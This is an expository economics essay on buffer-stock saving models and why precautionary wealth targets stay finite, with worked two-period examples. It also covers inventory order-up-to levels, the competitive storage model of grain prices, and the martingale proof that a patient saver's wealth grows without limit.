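# Buffer-stock saving models and why precautionary wealth targets stay finite

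## Precaution, impatience and the saving problem

Buffer-stock saving models describe how an agent with an uncertain income divides its resources between spending now and keeping a reserve. Economists built most of them to explain household saving. The agent fears low consumption, lacks full insurance against a bad year, and values the future less than the present. Under the right conditions, it rebuilds its reserve after bad luck and runs it down after good luck, so its wealth stays near a finite level.

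A finite precautionary wealth target needs explaining because misfortune is always possible and each extra unit in reserve adds a little more protection. The desire for protection alone therefore gives a rational agent no reason to stop saving. The usual explanation is that each unit saved is a unit not enjoyed today, and that the value of extra protection shrinks as the reserve grows while the desire to spend does not. This explanation is right for some agents and wrong for others, and telling them apart requires a precise statement of the agent's problem.

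### The saving problem

Time runs in periods, say years. At the start of year t the agent has cash on hand mₜ, meaning everything it could spend that year: its wealth, the return on that wealth, and its current income. Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, compare it to a bank balance just after the paycheck and the interest have come in. The agent consumes cₜ and keeps the rest. Each unit kept becomes R units next year, where R is the gross return, and then new income yₜ₊₁ arrives:

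mₜ₊₁ = R(mₜ − cₜ) + yₜ₊₁

The agent knows R but not yₜ₊₁. It chooses its spending, year by year and in the light of whatever income has turned up, to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

Here u is the utility of a year's consumption, and the discount factor β is the weight on next year's utility relative to this year's. Most of the literature uses u(c) = c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is relative risk aversion and determines how fast marginal utility (the value of one more unit of consumption) falls as consumption rises. In an example from Carroll (2001), *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, an agent with ρ = 2 would accept a guaranteed $66,666 in place of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, which pays $75,000 on average.

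The agent can move resources through time only by using a single safe bond. *An Introduction to Macroeconomics with Household Heterogeneity* (Krueger, 2025) contrasts this case with one in which households can buy a separate claim on every possible outcome. Those households insure their incomes fully and need no reserve against personal bad luck. The agent here can't buy that insurance, so it builds a buffer of savings instead.

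There must also be a limit on debt, or the agent could keep borrowing forever to repay earlier loans. Many models impose one directly, such as a rule that wealth may not fall below zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025), the current formal statement of the problem, requires only that the agent not die in debt, and a limit follows by backward reasoning. Suppose income in the last year might be zero. With ρ above 1, the utility of consuming nothing is minus infinity, so the agent will make sure to enter that year with positive wealth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If the lowest possible income is positive, the agent can borrow, but only as much as it could repay if it received the lowest possible income every year.

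An optimal plan has to survive small changes. Let the agent spend one unit less today. It loses u′(cₜ), the marginal utility of today's consumption. Next year it has R more units, each worth u′(cₜ₊₁), and it weights that gain by β. If the plan was already the best available, loss and gain are equal:

u′(cₜ) = βR · E[u′(cₜ₊₁)]

This is the Euler equation, where E is the average over all possible income outcomes. The left side can be larger than the right if a borrowing limit stops the agent from spending as much now as it would like. Without risk, the equation and the utility function above imply that consumption is multiplied by (Rβ)^(1/ρ) every year. Carroll and Shanker call this the absolute patience factor. When it is below 1, an unconstrained agent facing no risk chooses to let its consumption fall over time.

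### Why disliking risk is not enough

Precautionary saving is the extra amount an agent saves because its income is risky, compared with what it would save if its income were certain. Not every agent who dislikes risk saves more because of it.

Suppose an agent with quadratic utility u(c) = 4c − c² has cash of 1 today, R = β = 1, and one more year to live, in which its income will be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The agent dislikes this risk. A sure income of 1 would give it utility of 3, while the gamble gives 2.75 on average, and it would accept a sure 0.88 instead. Yet it saves nothing. Its marginal utility, 4 − 2c, is linear, so the bad outcome raises marginal utility tomorrow by exactly as much as the good outcome lowers it. Expected marginal utility, on the right side of the Euler equation, is therefore the same as if income were certain, and the agent saves the same amount as it would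 in that case.

For risk to change saving, marginal utility must fall more steeply at low consumption than at high consumption. A bad year then raises the value of an extra unit of consumption by more than a good year reduces it, so uncertainty raises the average value of an extra unit in the future, and the agent saves more. This property, convex marginal utility, is called prudence. Risk aversion depends on the second derivative of u and prudence on the third, so an agent can have one without the other.

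Quadratic utility was popular for a long time because it let economists solve saving problems by hand. But Carroll notes that it also implies that consumption beyond some level makes the agent worse off and that risk aversion increases with wealth, neither of which plausibly describes people.

### A two-period example

With ρ = 2, the same agent has utility −1/c and marginal utility 1/c². If it saves s, it consumes 1 − s today and its income plus s tomorrow.

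If tomorrow's income is certain to be 1, the Euler equation is 1/(1 − s)² = 1/(1 + s)², so s = 0. Consumption is already the same today and tomorrow, so the consumer gains nothing by saving or borrowing.

Let income be 0.5 or 1.5 instead. Were the agent still to save nothing, marginal utility today would be 1, while tomorrow it would be 4 in the bad case and 0.44 in the good one, an average of 2.22. A unit carried forward would be worth more than twice what it is worth now, so the agent saves until

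1/(1 − s)² = ½ · [1/(0.5 + s)² + 1/(1.5 + s)²]

At s = 0.15, the left side is 1.38 and the right side is 1.37. The exact solution is slightly lower, at 0.148. The agent consumes about 0.85 today and either 0.65 or 1.65 tomorrow. Since it would have saved nothing without the risk, the whole 0.15 is precautionary saving.

Impatience enters the equation as a factor β on the right side. With β = 0.7, the two sides meet at s = 0.08, where both equal 1.18. Impatience has halved saving without weakening the precautionary motive. With a certain income of 1, the same impatient agent would have borrowed 0.09 against it. Risk therefore raises its saving from −0.09 to 0.08, a change of 0.17, which is slightly more than risk adds to the patient agent's saving. Impatience lowers the amount the agent would save without risk. With β = 0.45, the two motives cancel exactly and the agent saves nothing.

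### How economists arrived at prudence

The idea of precautionary saving is older than its mathematical treatment. Friedman (1957) set out the permanent income hypothesis, the view that people spend according to their normal rather than their current income. His chapter *The Implications of the Pure Theory of Consumer Behavior* begins with a world of certainty, where people have two reasons to let spending differ from receipts: to even out consumption and to earn interest. Uncertainty adds a third, the wish for "a reserve for emergencies", whether from a fall in receipts or an unexpected need to spend.

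Friedman also saw that the size of a household's reserve matters only relative to its permanent income. Future earnings make poor collateral, so the household needs other wealth to protect itself. The higher the ratio of that wealth to permanent income, the less an additional reserve is worth and the more the household will consume. Doubling both wealth and income leaves the need for a larger reserve, relative to income, unchanged. Most later models keep the ratio of wealth to permanent income as their central variable.

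Friedman did not derive any of this from a maximization problem. According to Carroll, the formal models that followed in the 1960s and 1970s mostly dropped the emergency reserve because economists could solve them only by assuming away uncertainty or using quadratic utility.

The earliest exceptions used two periods, as in the example above, and other economists extended the analysis to many periods in the mid-1970s. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, named the "precautionary demand for saving" and tied it to a positive third derivative of utility. This condition, known as prudence, is plausible because most people would pay less to avoid a given gamble as they grow richer. Their absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, therefore declines with wealth, which is possible only if u‴ is positive.

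Risk to income and risk to the return on saving affect saving differently. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, started from two older remarks that appear to conflict. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an insecure job to save more than a man with a safe one, while Alfred Marshall blamed the thriftlessness of earlier ages on insecurity, because a stronger man might take what a peasant had saved. Sandmo pointed out that Boulding was writing about risk to income and Marshall about risk to the savings themselves. When income is risky, saving is the only certain part of tomorrow's resources, and more risk increases saving, given a version of declining risk aversion. When the return on saving is risky, each extra unit saved increases both expected consumption and its spread. The agent then wants to expose less to loss, but also wants to hold more to avoid ending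 up with very little. With the utility function used here and no other income, greater risk to the return reduces saving if ρ is below 1, increases it if ρ is above 1, and has no effect if ρ equals 1.

In 1990 Miles Kimball introduced a measure of the precautionary motive's strength by taking the standard measure of risk aversion one derivative further. Absolute prudence is −u‴/u″, and multiplying it by consumption gives relative prudence. For the utility function c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), relative prudence is ρ + 1. A small risk with variance σ² raises expected marginal utility by about as much as a certain loss of ½σ² times absolute prudence. In the two-period example the variance is 0.25 and absolute prudence at a consumption of 1 is 3, so the risk acts like a sure loss of 0.375 tomorrow. A patient agent would spread such a loss evenly over both periods by saving 0.19. The true answer was 0.15, which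 differs because the approximation is for small risks and a swing of half one's income is not small.

Carroll and Kimball explain that the precautionary motive is stronger than risk aversion whenever extra wealth would lead an agent to take on more risk. Prudence of ρ + 1 with risk aversion of ρ is one example.

### The two forces

Absolute prudence in this family of utility functions is (ρ + 1)/c, which falls as consumption rises. A rich agent facing a given risk to its income therefore does less precautionary saving than a poor one. Keeping tomorrow's income at 0.5 or 1.5 (or a certain 1, for comparison) and varying the cash the agent has today gives the following amounts saved:

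| Cash today | β = 1, certain income | β = 1, risky income | β = 0.7, certain income | β = 0.7, risky income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 4.04 | 3.56 | 3.60 |

For the patient agent, the precautionary part drops from 0.15 to 0.09 and then to 0.04 as cash grows, because income is just as risky but pays for a shrinking share of the agent's future consumption. The effect of impatience grows with cash instead. With β = 0.7 and no risk, an agent at any level of cash wants tomorrow's consumption to be 0.84 (the absolute patience factor) of today's, so the more resources it has, the more units it spends early.

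Whether precaution or impatience dominates depends on how much cash the agent has. With cash of 1, an impatient agent facing risk consumes 0.92 today and expects to consume 1.08 tomorrow, so precaution outweighs impatience. With cash of 3, it consumes 2.08 today and expects to consume 1.92 tomorrow, so impatience outweighs precaution. The two balance when cash is about 1.93.

A two-period model cannot show wealth settling at a target, because the agent consumes everything that remains in the second period. With no last period, the agent decides how much to save every year, starting from the wealth left over from the year before. Carroll describes this as a tug-of-war between impatience and prudence, in which the precautionary motive strengthens as wealth declines until it stops the decline. Carroll and Kimball add that the exact nature of the income risk matters less to the outcome than the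 assumption of impatience. In the simplest case, with no income growth, they require that Rβ be less than 1, which means the interest rate must be lower than the rate at which the agent discounts the future.

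## Inventories and commodity stocks: how holding costs cap a reserve (from 1951)

The saver in the previous section stops accumulating wealth because they value consumption now more than consumption later. A warehouse manager without that preference may also stop adding stock, because storing goods costs money. Inventory theorists solved this simpler problem in the early 1950s. Their solution requires only a holding cost, not impatience or prudence. A holding cost is whatever the owner gives up by keeping a unit in reserve, such as a storage fee, losses from decay, or the value of using the unit now. For a saver, impatience acts as an implicit holding cost.

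### The order-up-to level

In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) asked how much stock an organization should hold at the start of a period when it knows only the probability distribution of demand. They wrote the paper at a RAND Corporation logistics conference with hospitals and government agencies in mind as well as firms, and thought the idea would also apply to reserves of manpower and stand-by equipment.

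Let p be the cost of being one unit short and h the cost of having one unit left over. Suppose the organization holds S units and considers adding another. If demand turns out to be S or less, the extra unit stays on the shelf and costs h. If demand is higher, the extra unit saves p. Writing F(S) for the probability that demand is at most S, the expected cost of the extra unit is h · F(S) and its expected benefit is p · [1 − F(S)]. The cost grows with S and the benefit shrinks, so the organization should keep adding units until the two are equal:

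F(S*) = p/(p + h)

The best stock S* is therefore a quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below with probability p/(p + h). Inventory theorists call it the order-up-to level because the organization restocks to that level each period. Arrow and colleagues derived a more general condition that allows for bulk discounts and a lump-sum penalty for running out. Without those two terms, it reduces to this formula. In their one-period model, leftover goods are worthless, so h is the purchase price plus the storage cost. The shortage cost p is the lost value plus the penalty, minus the money saved by not buying and storing the unit.

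Take demand that follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and let p = 9.

| Holding cost h | Chance of meeting all demand | Best stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 126 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 146 |
| 0.01 | 99.89% | 161 |
| 0.001 | 99.989% | 174 |

Successive tenfold cuts in the holding cost add 20, 15 and 13 units to the stock. The stock grows slowly as storage gets cheaper, but without limit. At h = 0 the organization would have to meet demand with certainty, and no finite stock is enough for that because normally distributed demand has no maximum. If demand could never exceed 180, the organization would have no reason to hold more than 180 units, even with free storage. A finite reserve therefore requires either a holding cost or a known maximum demand.

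The organization holds more than average demand because shortages cost more than leftovers; uncertainty alone would not justify a reserve. When a missing unit and a leftover unit cost the same, the best stock is 100, which is what the organization would hold if demand were certain. When a missing unit costs p = 1 and a leftover unit costs h = 9, the best stock is 74. The quadratic-utility agent of the previous section also faced uncertainty but saved nothing extra, because good and bad outcomes balanced.

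In practice managers can seldom measure p, so Arrow and colleagues suggested checking any guess against the chance of running out that it implies. In the example, h = 1 implies that the organization runs short in one period out of ten. A manager who finds that unacceptable has underestimated the cost of a shortage.

### Many periods without discounting

The one-period formula contains no discount factor because all its costs fall in the same period. Arrow and colleagues showed that impatience does not have to enter the formula even when leftover stock carries over to the next period.

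In their many-period model, each order costs a fixed amount K, each period with a shortage costs a fixed penalty A, and each unit in stock costs h per period. They studied rules under which the organization orders enough to bring the stock back up to S whenever it falls to s or below. Without discounting, the total cost over an endless future is infinite under every such rule, so the organization cannot use total cost to choose between them. However, the average cost per period settles at a finite value that does not depend on the initial stock, and the organization can choose s and S to minimize that average.

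They worked out a case in which demand is exponentially distributed with a mean of one unit per period. The reordering point is then

s = ln(A/h) − ln(1 + D)

where D is the gap between S and s. Minimizing the average cost over D as well gives D = √(2K/h). With K = 2, A = 100 and h = 1, the organization should reorder when its stock falls to 3.5 and fill up to 5.5. With h = 0.1 it should reorder at 4.9 and fill up to 11.2. Both levels are finite for any positive h, and both rise without limit as h goes to zero.

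A positive storage cost does not always cap a reserve, because the cost of holding more must exceed whatever the owner gains by accumulating it. If the supplier gives bulk discounts, ordering one more unit may lower the bill by more than the unit costs to store. Arrow and colleagues noted that no finite order is then optimal, even when the organization knows future demand exactly.

### When traders hold the stock

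*Optimal Inventory Policy* left out speculation and treated prices as given. Neither simplification works in a grain market, where traders store grain because they expect its price to rise, and the amount they store changes both today's price and next year's.

Robert Gustafson analyzed this problem in a 1958 US Department of Agriculture bulletin on grain carryovers. Paul Samuelson's *Stochastic Speculative Price* (1971) described how speculation links the prices of wheat at different dates even though nobody can forecast the harvest. In 1983, José Scheinkman and Jack Schechtman added farmers who respond to expected prices, and Jeffrey Williams and Brian Wright developed the theory further in a 1991 book. Economists now call this theory the competitive storage model.

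Gouel, Ma and Stachurski (2023), in *Interest Rate Dynamics and Commodity Prices*, give a recent version with all three holding costs. A trader who buys a ton of grain today pays the price Pₜ and a storage fee f. Some of the grain rots, so next year the trader has R tons, with R below 1. The trader could also have earned interest at rate r on the money, so next year's revenue counts for only β = 1/(1 + r) of its face value. Competition among traders then requires

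Pₜ ≥ βR · E[Pₜ₊₁] − f

with equality whenever anybody holds stock. If the right side were larger, storing would be profitable, and traders would buy more grain until they had pushed today's price up and next year's expected price down far enough to remove the profit. If the left side is larger, storing loses money and traders sell everything they have. They can't go further than that, because nobody can bring grain back from next year's harvest.

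Suppose wheat costs $200 a ton, storage costs $4, 2% of the grain rots and the interest rate is 5%. Storing pays only if the expected price next year is at least (200 + 4) × 1.05/0.98, or about $219. *Price convergence in grain markets with seasonal differences*, a December 2025 study, uses a similar rule to explain why grain prices climb over the months after a harvest. As long as traders keep grain in storage, the expected price has to rise by interest plus storage costs.

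When there is no storage fee and the store is not empty, the pricing condition is the Euler equation of the previous section with price in place of marginal utility. *Bubble Troubles?* (Bobenrieth, Bobenrieth and Wright, 2014) makes this link explicit with a model in which price equals consumers' marginal utility and competing traders store as much as would a planner maximizing the discounted value of consumption. The harvest corresponds to the saver's income, and the rule that stocks cannot be negative corresponds to a ban on borrowing.

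Gouel and colleagues prove that traders hold stock only when consuming the whole current supply would push the price below a threshold. That threshold is βR times the price traders would expect next year if they carried nothing over, minus the fee.

In a market where the harvest is 80 or 120 with equal chance and the price is 300 minus twice the amount consumed, the price without storage would be 140 in bad years and 60 in good ones. If traders can store grain with no fee and no decay at an interest rate of 25% (β = 0.8), the threshold price is 87. This rate is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic short. After a good harvest with an empty store, traders put away 8.8 units, and the price is 77.5 instead of 60. Further consecutive good harvests raise the stock to 14.5, 18.2 and 20.6, and it approaches 25 but never passes it. One bad harvest empties the store, because even with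 25 units carried over, the market has only 105 to consume, and the resulting price of 90 is above the threshold.

### Why the stock stops growing

The ceiling of 25 comes from the interest cost. When the stock is at its ceiling, another good harvest adds nothing to it, so people consume the full 120 and the price is 60. Traders will hold grain at that price only if 60 equals 0.8 times the average of next year's two possible prices. The price after a good harvest is again 60, so the price after a bad one must be 90. At that price people consume 105, of which 25 comes from the store.

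A lower interest rate raises the ceiling. With β = 0.9, the price after a bad harvest would have to be only 73, which takes at least 33 units from the store. With β = 1, it would have to be 60, the same as after a good harvest. No finite stock could keep the price there, because by the same reasoning it would have to stay at 60 through a second bad year, a third, and so on.

Bobenrieth and colleagues show that the ceiling holds more generally, when interest is the only holding cost and the size of the harvest has an upper limit. Above a certain level of supply, people consume so much that even the best possible harvest leaves less grain available the following year.

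When the interest rate is constant, the standard requirement is that interest plus decay be positive. Gouel and colleagues relax this because real (after-inflation) interest rates are sometimes negative. They require only that the long-run yield on safe bonds plus the rate of decay be positive, which allows long spells of negative rates. They also prove that in a range of standard settings no equilibrium price exists if this sum is negative, because traders would then want unlimited inventories. They estimate from US data for 1962 to 2022 that the real one-year interest rate averaged about 0.6%, with a standard deviation of about 3%. The condition holds at those values even for a commodity that does not decay, but the margin can be thin, and the condition would fail if the average were low enough or the swings large or persistent enough.

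Karimi, Salavati and Adibi (2026) use a similar condition in *Storage Options and Endogenous Commodity Prices in Continuous Time*, where a commodity's owner can sell at any moment and treats waiting as an option. To prove that an equilibrium exists, they assume that the growth term in supply is no larger than the discount rate plus the decay rate. In their computations, a higher discount rate makes owners sell at once in a wider range of market conditions. More volatility raises the value of waiting but moves the selling point only modestly, so in this model the holding cost affects the decision to sell much more than risk does.

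Stocks in these models also run out from time to time. Gouel and colleagues show that, in an example economy with a storage fee, stocks are certain to run out eventually. If traders always held some stock, the expected price would have to rise by the holding cost every year forever. This is impossible because the price never exceeds what people would pay if the worst harvest came when the store was empty.

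That argument fails if the price has no upper limit. If the harvest can be zero and people would pay any price for the last grain, traders never sell everything, just as a saver who might earn nothing next year always keeps some wealth. Scheinkman and Schechtman set this case aside as unrealistic because the price would rise indefinitely, like that of an exhaustible resource. Bobenrieth and colleagues found that only the expected price does so. It rises at the rate of interest because of rare and enormous spikes, while the actual price eventually falls far behind it. In a simulation with 4% interest, the price stayed below the original forecast after year 23 and below half of it from year 39. The stock still remains bounded, so a reserve can have a ceiling even if it never runs out.

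### Testing the model on commodity prices

If the model is right, prices should be fairly stable while traders have stock to sell and should jump when they run out. Stocks should also link prices over time, because grain carried over from a good year keeps the next year's price down.

Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, compared these predictions with the prices of thirteen commodities. The model accounted for the lopsided distribution of prices and for their rare but violent jumps. For most of the commodities, the average and variance of next year's price, given this year's, also matched the theory. But prices were highly autocorrelated, meaning that a high price one year tended to be followed by a high price the next, and the two conceded that they could not fully explain this.

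Deaton and Laroque were more pessimistic in their next study, *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics* (1996). They found that speculation can add substantial autocorrelation to prices that would otherwise have little, but concluded that it does not explain the persistence in the data. Deaton later wrote of a theory that is at odds with the evidence, though "it is far from obvious what is wrong" with it.

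Part of the problem was the computation. Cafiero and colleagues (2011), in *The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model*, reused the same data, model and estimation method but calculated the equilibrium price on a much finer grid of points. The price function bends sharply where storage begins, and a coarse grid can blur the bend. The finer grid gave quite different estimates for most commodities. For seven of them (coffee, copper, jute, maize, palm oil, sugar and tin), the estimated model now produced as much autocorrelation as the data contain. In these estimates, consumers respond little to price and, except for sugar, the store is rarely empty. Both help explain the persistence, since one year's price affects the next only through stock carried over.

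Legrand (2023), in *“The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model” by Cafiero et al.*, set out to reproduce and extend the re-estimation's results and still described the model's validity as contested. Prices also drift over decades for reasons unrelated to storage, which is a major complication because slow drift looks like persistence. Bobenrieth, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the empirical commodity storage model back on track*, argue that even a seemingly negligible trend has crucial implications for tests of the model. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model with Stochastic Trends in Commodity Prices* (2020) lets the trend vary at random and finds that it accounts for a large part of the variation in prices, though storage still makes a significant contribution.

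Prices alone are weak evidence about a theory of stocks, so Legrand and Gouel (2022), in *The Role of Storage in Commodity Markets*, also used quantities. They combined four major grains by calorie content and estimated a model with several supply and demand shocks, long-run trends and farmers who respond to prices. It matched most of the features of the data that they checked. This is probably the best support the storage model has so far, though it required a much richer version than Gustafson's.

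The estimates are less informative about which holding cost keeps stocks down. Cafiero and colleagues obtained their results with a constant storage fee and no decay. But Gouel and colleagues, citing the work on grains, report that different types of storage cost have indistinguishable effects on the usual summary statistics of prices, so they model all storage costs as decay in their simulations.

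### What happens when interest rates rise

Interest is the holding cost that changes most visibly, so it allows a more direct test of whether holding costs limit the reserve. If they do, traders should sell stock when rates rise, and prices should fall.

Gouel and colleagues simulated a one-percentage-point rise in the real interest rate. When the change affects only the cost of storage, the price falls at once and takes two to four years to recover. Stocks move more slowly because each sale lowers the price and makes the next sale less attractive. They reach their lowest point more than a year after the shock and are still below normal four years later. The price response is about twice as large when supply is very plentiful (the 95th percentile) as when it is fairly scarce (the 25th), because traders have less stock to sell when supply is scarce.

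Higher rates also slow the economy and reduce demand for commodities. When the simulation includes this effect, prices fall about three times as much. Stocks drop at first but then rise above their normal level, as traders buy cheap grain expecting demand to recover. A higher holding cost therefore does not necessarily shrink the reserve if the same shock also makes holding more rewarding. Persistent demand shocks raise the autocorrelation of simulated prices from 0.61 to 0.88, which suggests another source for the persistence that troubled Deaton and Laroque.

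Most empirical studies that Gouel and colleagues review find that commodity prices fall when interest rates rise, although in 2022 Lutz Kilian and Xiaoqing Zhou found no such effect for oil. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a booming economy can push up interest rates and commodity prices together. In the simulations without the demand effect, higher interest rates also make prices more volatile, because stocks fall and a smaller reserve absorbs less of a bad harvest. In 2018, Joseph Gruber and Robert Vigfusson found the same association in market data.

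## Why a patient saver accumulates without limit (1976–2000)

When βR = 1, the return on saving exactly offsets impatience, so the saver gives up nothing by holding wealth. When βR is above 1, the saver gains by postponing consumption even without risk. In both cases, if income stays random, wealth and consumption eventually pass every finite level and stay above it, with probability one. Economists established this in stages between the mid-1970s and 2000.

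### Why there is no ceiling

The reasoning that ruled out a ceiling on grain stocks at β = 1 also applies to a saver with βR = 1, as Angeletos showed in *Self Insurance and Risk Taking* (2004). Suppose income is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the saver cannot borrow, and cash on hand has a ceiling. At the ceiling, a good year leaves cash and marginal utility unchanged, while a bad year lowers cash and raises marginal utility. The saver would do better to save more, so the next good year would take cash above the supposed ceiling.

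The argument does not show what wealth does instead. Wealth might forever keep reaching new records and then falling back to zero, and researchers needed a different method to rule that out.

### Schechtman's result

In his Berkeley thesis, *Some Applications of Competitive Prices to Dynamic Programming Problems Under Uncertainty*, Schechtman (1973) studied a consumer with no impatience (β = 1) whose savings earn no interest (R = 1). The consumer cannot borrow, and income is an independent draw from the same distribution each year. Schechtman solved the problem for a fixed number of years and then let that number grow. His better-known article followed in 1976.

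Schechtman found that a consumer with random income, however rich, always spends less than the average income, even though good and bad years even out over a long life. Spending approaches the average only as the consumer's cash goes to infinity. If income were certain, a consumer with enough cash would spend the average income every year.

Cash therefore rises, on average, by the gap between average income and spending. The gap narrows as the consumer grows richer but never closes, so there is no target, meaning a level at which cash is expected to stay unchanged. Schechtman also proved that cash goes to infinity with probability one. Consumption does not grow without limit, because wealth that earns no interest cannot pay for a permanent rise in spending.

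The ban on borrowing matters. In Menahem Yaari's earlier version, the same consumer could borrow freely at zero interest but had to repay everything by the end of life. Spending then converges to average income at every level of wealth.

Truman Bewley's *The permanent income hypothesis* (1977) kept the ban on borrowing but let both income and tastes fluctuate, with each year's values depending on earlier ones. It also allowed some impatience. As the horizon lengthens and β approaches 1, the consumer's marginal utility approaches a constant, which means that in the limit saving alone insures the consumer completely against risk. Bewley was trying to formalize Friedman's permanent income hypothesis, and this result is a version of it for sufficiently patient households with long enough lives.

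These results concern limiting cases in which impatience disappears. Sotomayor's *On income fluctuations and capital gains* (1984) and a working paper that Chamberlain and Wilson circulated the same year studied consumers who discount the future and earn interest. Sotomayor assumed independent income draws but allowed unbounded utility. The published version of Chamberlain and Wilson's paper, *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (2000), assumed bounded utility but allowed almost any pattern of income and interest rates.

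### The martingale argument

Chamberlain and Wilson's proof follows one quantity, marginal utility multiplied by (βR)ᵗ:

Mₜ = (βR)ᵗ · u′(cₜ)

The Euler equation, with the inequality that a borrowing limit introduces, is u′(cₜ) ≥ βR · E[u′(cₜ₊₁)]. Multiplying both sides by (βR)ᵗ gives

Mₜ ≥ E[Mₜ₊₁]

M is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value next period is never above its value now. M is also never negative, because more consumption always has some value. In 1953 Joseph Doob published a proof that every non-negative supermartingale converges, with probability one, to a finite limit. The limit can depend on which random shocks occur.

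To see why, suppose M is the price of a share that cannot fall below zero and that nobody ever expects to rise. If the price kept moving from below 1 to above 2 and back, an investor could repeatedly buy below 1 and sell above 2. The profits would grow without limit, while the investor could lose at most 1 on the last purchase. This strategy would have a positive expected profit, which is impossible if no purchase is ever expected to gain. So the price must eventually stop swinging between any two levels, which means it settles down.

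Suppose first that βR is above 1. The factor (βR)ᵗ grows without limit, but its product with marginal utility stays finite, so marginal utility must go to zero. Since marginal utility is positive at every finite level of consumption, consumption must go to infinity. With β = 0.97 and R = 1.05, for example, βR is 1.0185, and after a century the factor is 6.25. Expected marginal utility is then at most 16% of its initial value. The income process hardly matters in this case, as long as the consumer receives some income at some point.

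When βR = 1, the factor is always 1, so M equals marginal utility, which must therefore converge. Consumption must then either converge to a finite level or grow without limit, and income risk rules out a finite level.

Two households have the same wealth and the same planned consumption, and the interest rate is 5%. One has a good year and the other a bad year, so their incomes differ by one unit that year, but are identical afterward. If neither changes its consumption, the gap between their wealth grows by 5% a year, to 11 units after 50 years and 131 after a century. At least one household's debt or wealth must then grow without limit. Lenders forbid unlimited debt, and unlimited wealth that is never spent is wasteful, so at least one household has to change its consumption.

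A household whose income stays random faces such a fork repeatedly. Its consumption can stay near a finite level forever only if the discounted value of its future income turns out to be almost exactly enough to pay for it. Because nobody can know that in advance when risk persists, consumption tends to infinity.

This argument requires marginal utility to be non-negative, as a comparison with quadratic utility shows. In *Consumption*, Violante works out the case of a household with quadratic utility, βR = 1, no borrowing limit and independent draws of income. The household's wealth changes each year by the difference between actual and average income, so wealth follows a random walk with no upward drift, and consumption moves with it. Quadratic utility makes marginal utility negative once consumption is high enough, so M has no lower bound and Doob's theorem does not apply.

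The argument also depends on the agent always valuing more consumption. If marginal utility reaches zero at some finite level of consumption, and the agent can leave resources unused, the same reasoning implies that consumption rises to that level and stops.

### The same income without the risk

By contrast, Chamberlain and Wilson prove that when income is certain and βR = 1, consumption never falls. It rises to the highest level the household could sustain from some date onward if it began that date with no wealth. This level is finite unless the discounted value of future income is unbounded.

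If a household knows that its income will alternate between 1.5 and 0.5, and R = 1.05, it can start with nothing in a good year and consume 1.012 a year forever. It saves 0.488 in the good year, which grows to 0.512 by the bad year. It spends this along with the 0.5 it earns that year, so its savings alternate between 0.488 and zero.

If the same two incomes arrive at random with equal chance, no reserve is ever large enough. Average income is still 1 and a bad year is no worse than before, but the household can no longer rule out a run of bad years long enough to exhaust its savings.

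### What kind of risk is required

At a constant interest rate, Chamberlain and Wilson require the discounted value of all future income to remain uncertain. For some positive number ε, this value must have more than an ε chance of falling outside any given range of width ε, at every date and after any history. If income has an upper limit, it is enough that the variance of this value, given everything known so far, never falls below some fixed positive number. Income does not have to be independent over time or follow a stable distribution.

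Risk therefore has to persist, so a worker whose wage is random until retirement and whose pension is then fixed does not meet the condition. With βR = 1, this worker's consumption settles after retirement at a finite level that depends on earlier wage shocks.

Access to credit does not stop wealth from diverging. Chamberlain and Wilson allow any debt limit under which the household can always meet the next year's limit. They measure wealth from the lowest permitted level, which turns each problem with borrowing into one without it. A household with a looser limit never holds more wealth than it would under a tighter one, but its wealth still goes to infinity.

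Assuming bounded utility is restrictive because the utility function in most saving models, c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), is unbounded. Sotomayor's treatment of unbounded utility is therefore an important complement, although it covers only independent income draws.

Precautionary saving, in which risk makes people save more, accounts for higher average wealth but not for unlimited growth. Chamberlain and Wilson call this kind of explanation "a bit misleading", and over a finite horizon it can be wrong. They give the example of a consumer with quadratic utility whose income is multiplied each year by a random factor averaging 1. Over any fixed number of years, this consumer does best to spend exactly its income each year, and its expected consumption never rises. Chamberlain and Wilson concede that they found no explanation that does not rely on the convergence theorem.

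The shape of marginal utility is part of the answer. Their proof doesn't assume prudence, but it does assume that marginal utility is always positive and falls as consumption rises. A curve that falls forever without reaching zero has to flatten out eventually, so the assumptions imply convexity over large ranges of consumption, even if marginal utility is a straight line over some stretch. Borrowing limits add a separate reason to save, even with quadratic utility. Krueger shows that a household that may be unable to borrow in a future bad year consumes less today.

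### When the interest rate is random too

With a varying interest rate, the factor (βR)ᵗ becomes βᵗ times the product of all the returns so far. If this product goes to infinity, so does consumption, by the same argument as before. For returns that follow a stable random pattern, Chamberlain and Wilson show that this happens whenever

E[log(βR)] > 0

Angeletos summarizes the requirement as an average interest rate above the discount rate, but the theorem's test uses average logarithms, which is stricter. Suppose the gross return R is 1.3 or 0.8 with equal chance and β = 0.96. The average return is 5%, above the discount rate of about 4.2%. But one good year and one bad year together turn 1 unit of savings into 1.04, which is growth of about 2% a year. Because this is below the discount rate, the expected logarithm of βR is negative and the theorem does not apply.

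Wealth may still grow without bound in this example. *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* (2019) proves that a solution exists when the expected value of the product of discount factors and returns shrinks in the long run. Here β times the average return is 1.008, so that condition also fails, and neither result applies to the example.

Chamberlain and Wilson show that if E[log(βR)] is exactly zero and returns vary enough, consumption has no upper bound even when income is certain, provided that the influence of past returns fades quickly enough. This result is weaker than divergence, because consumption may fall back between its peaks.

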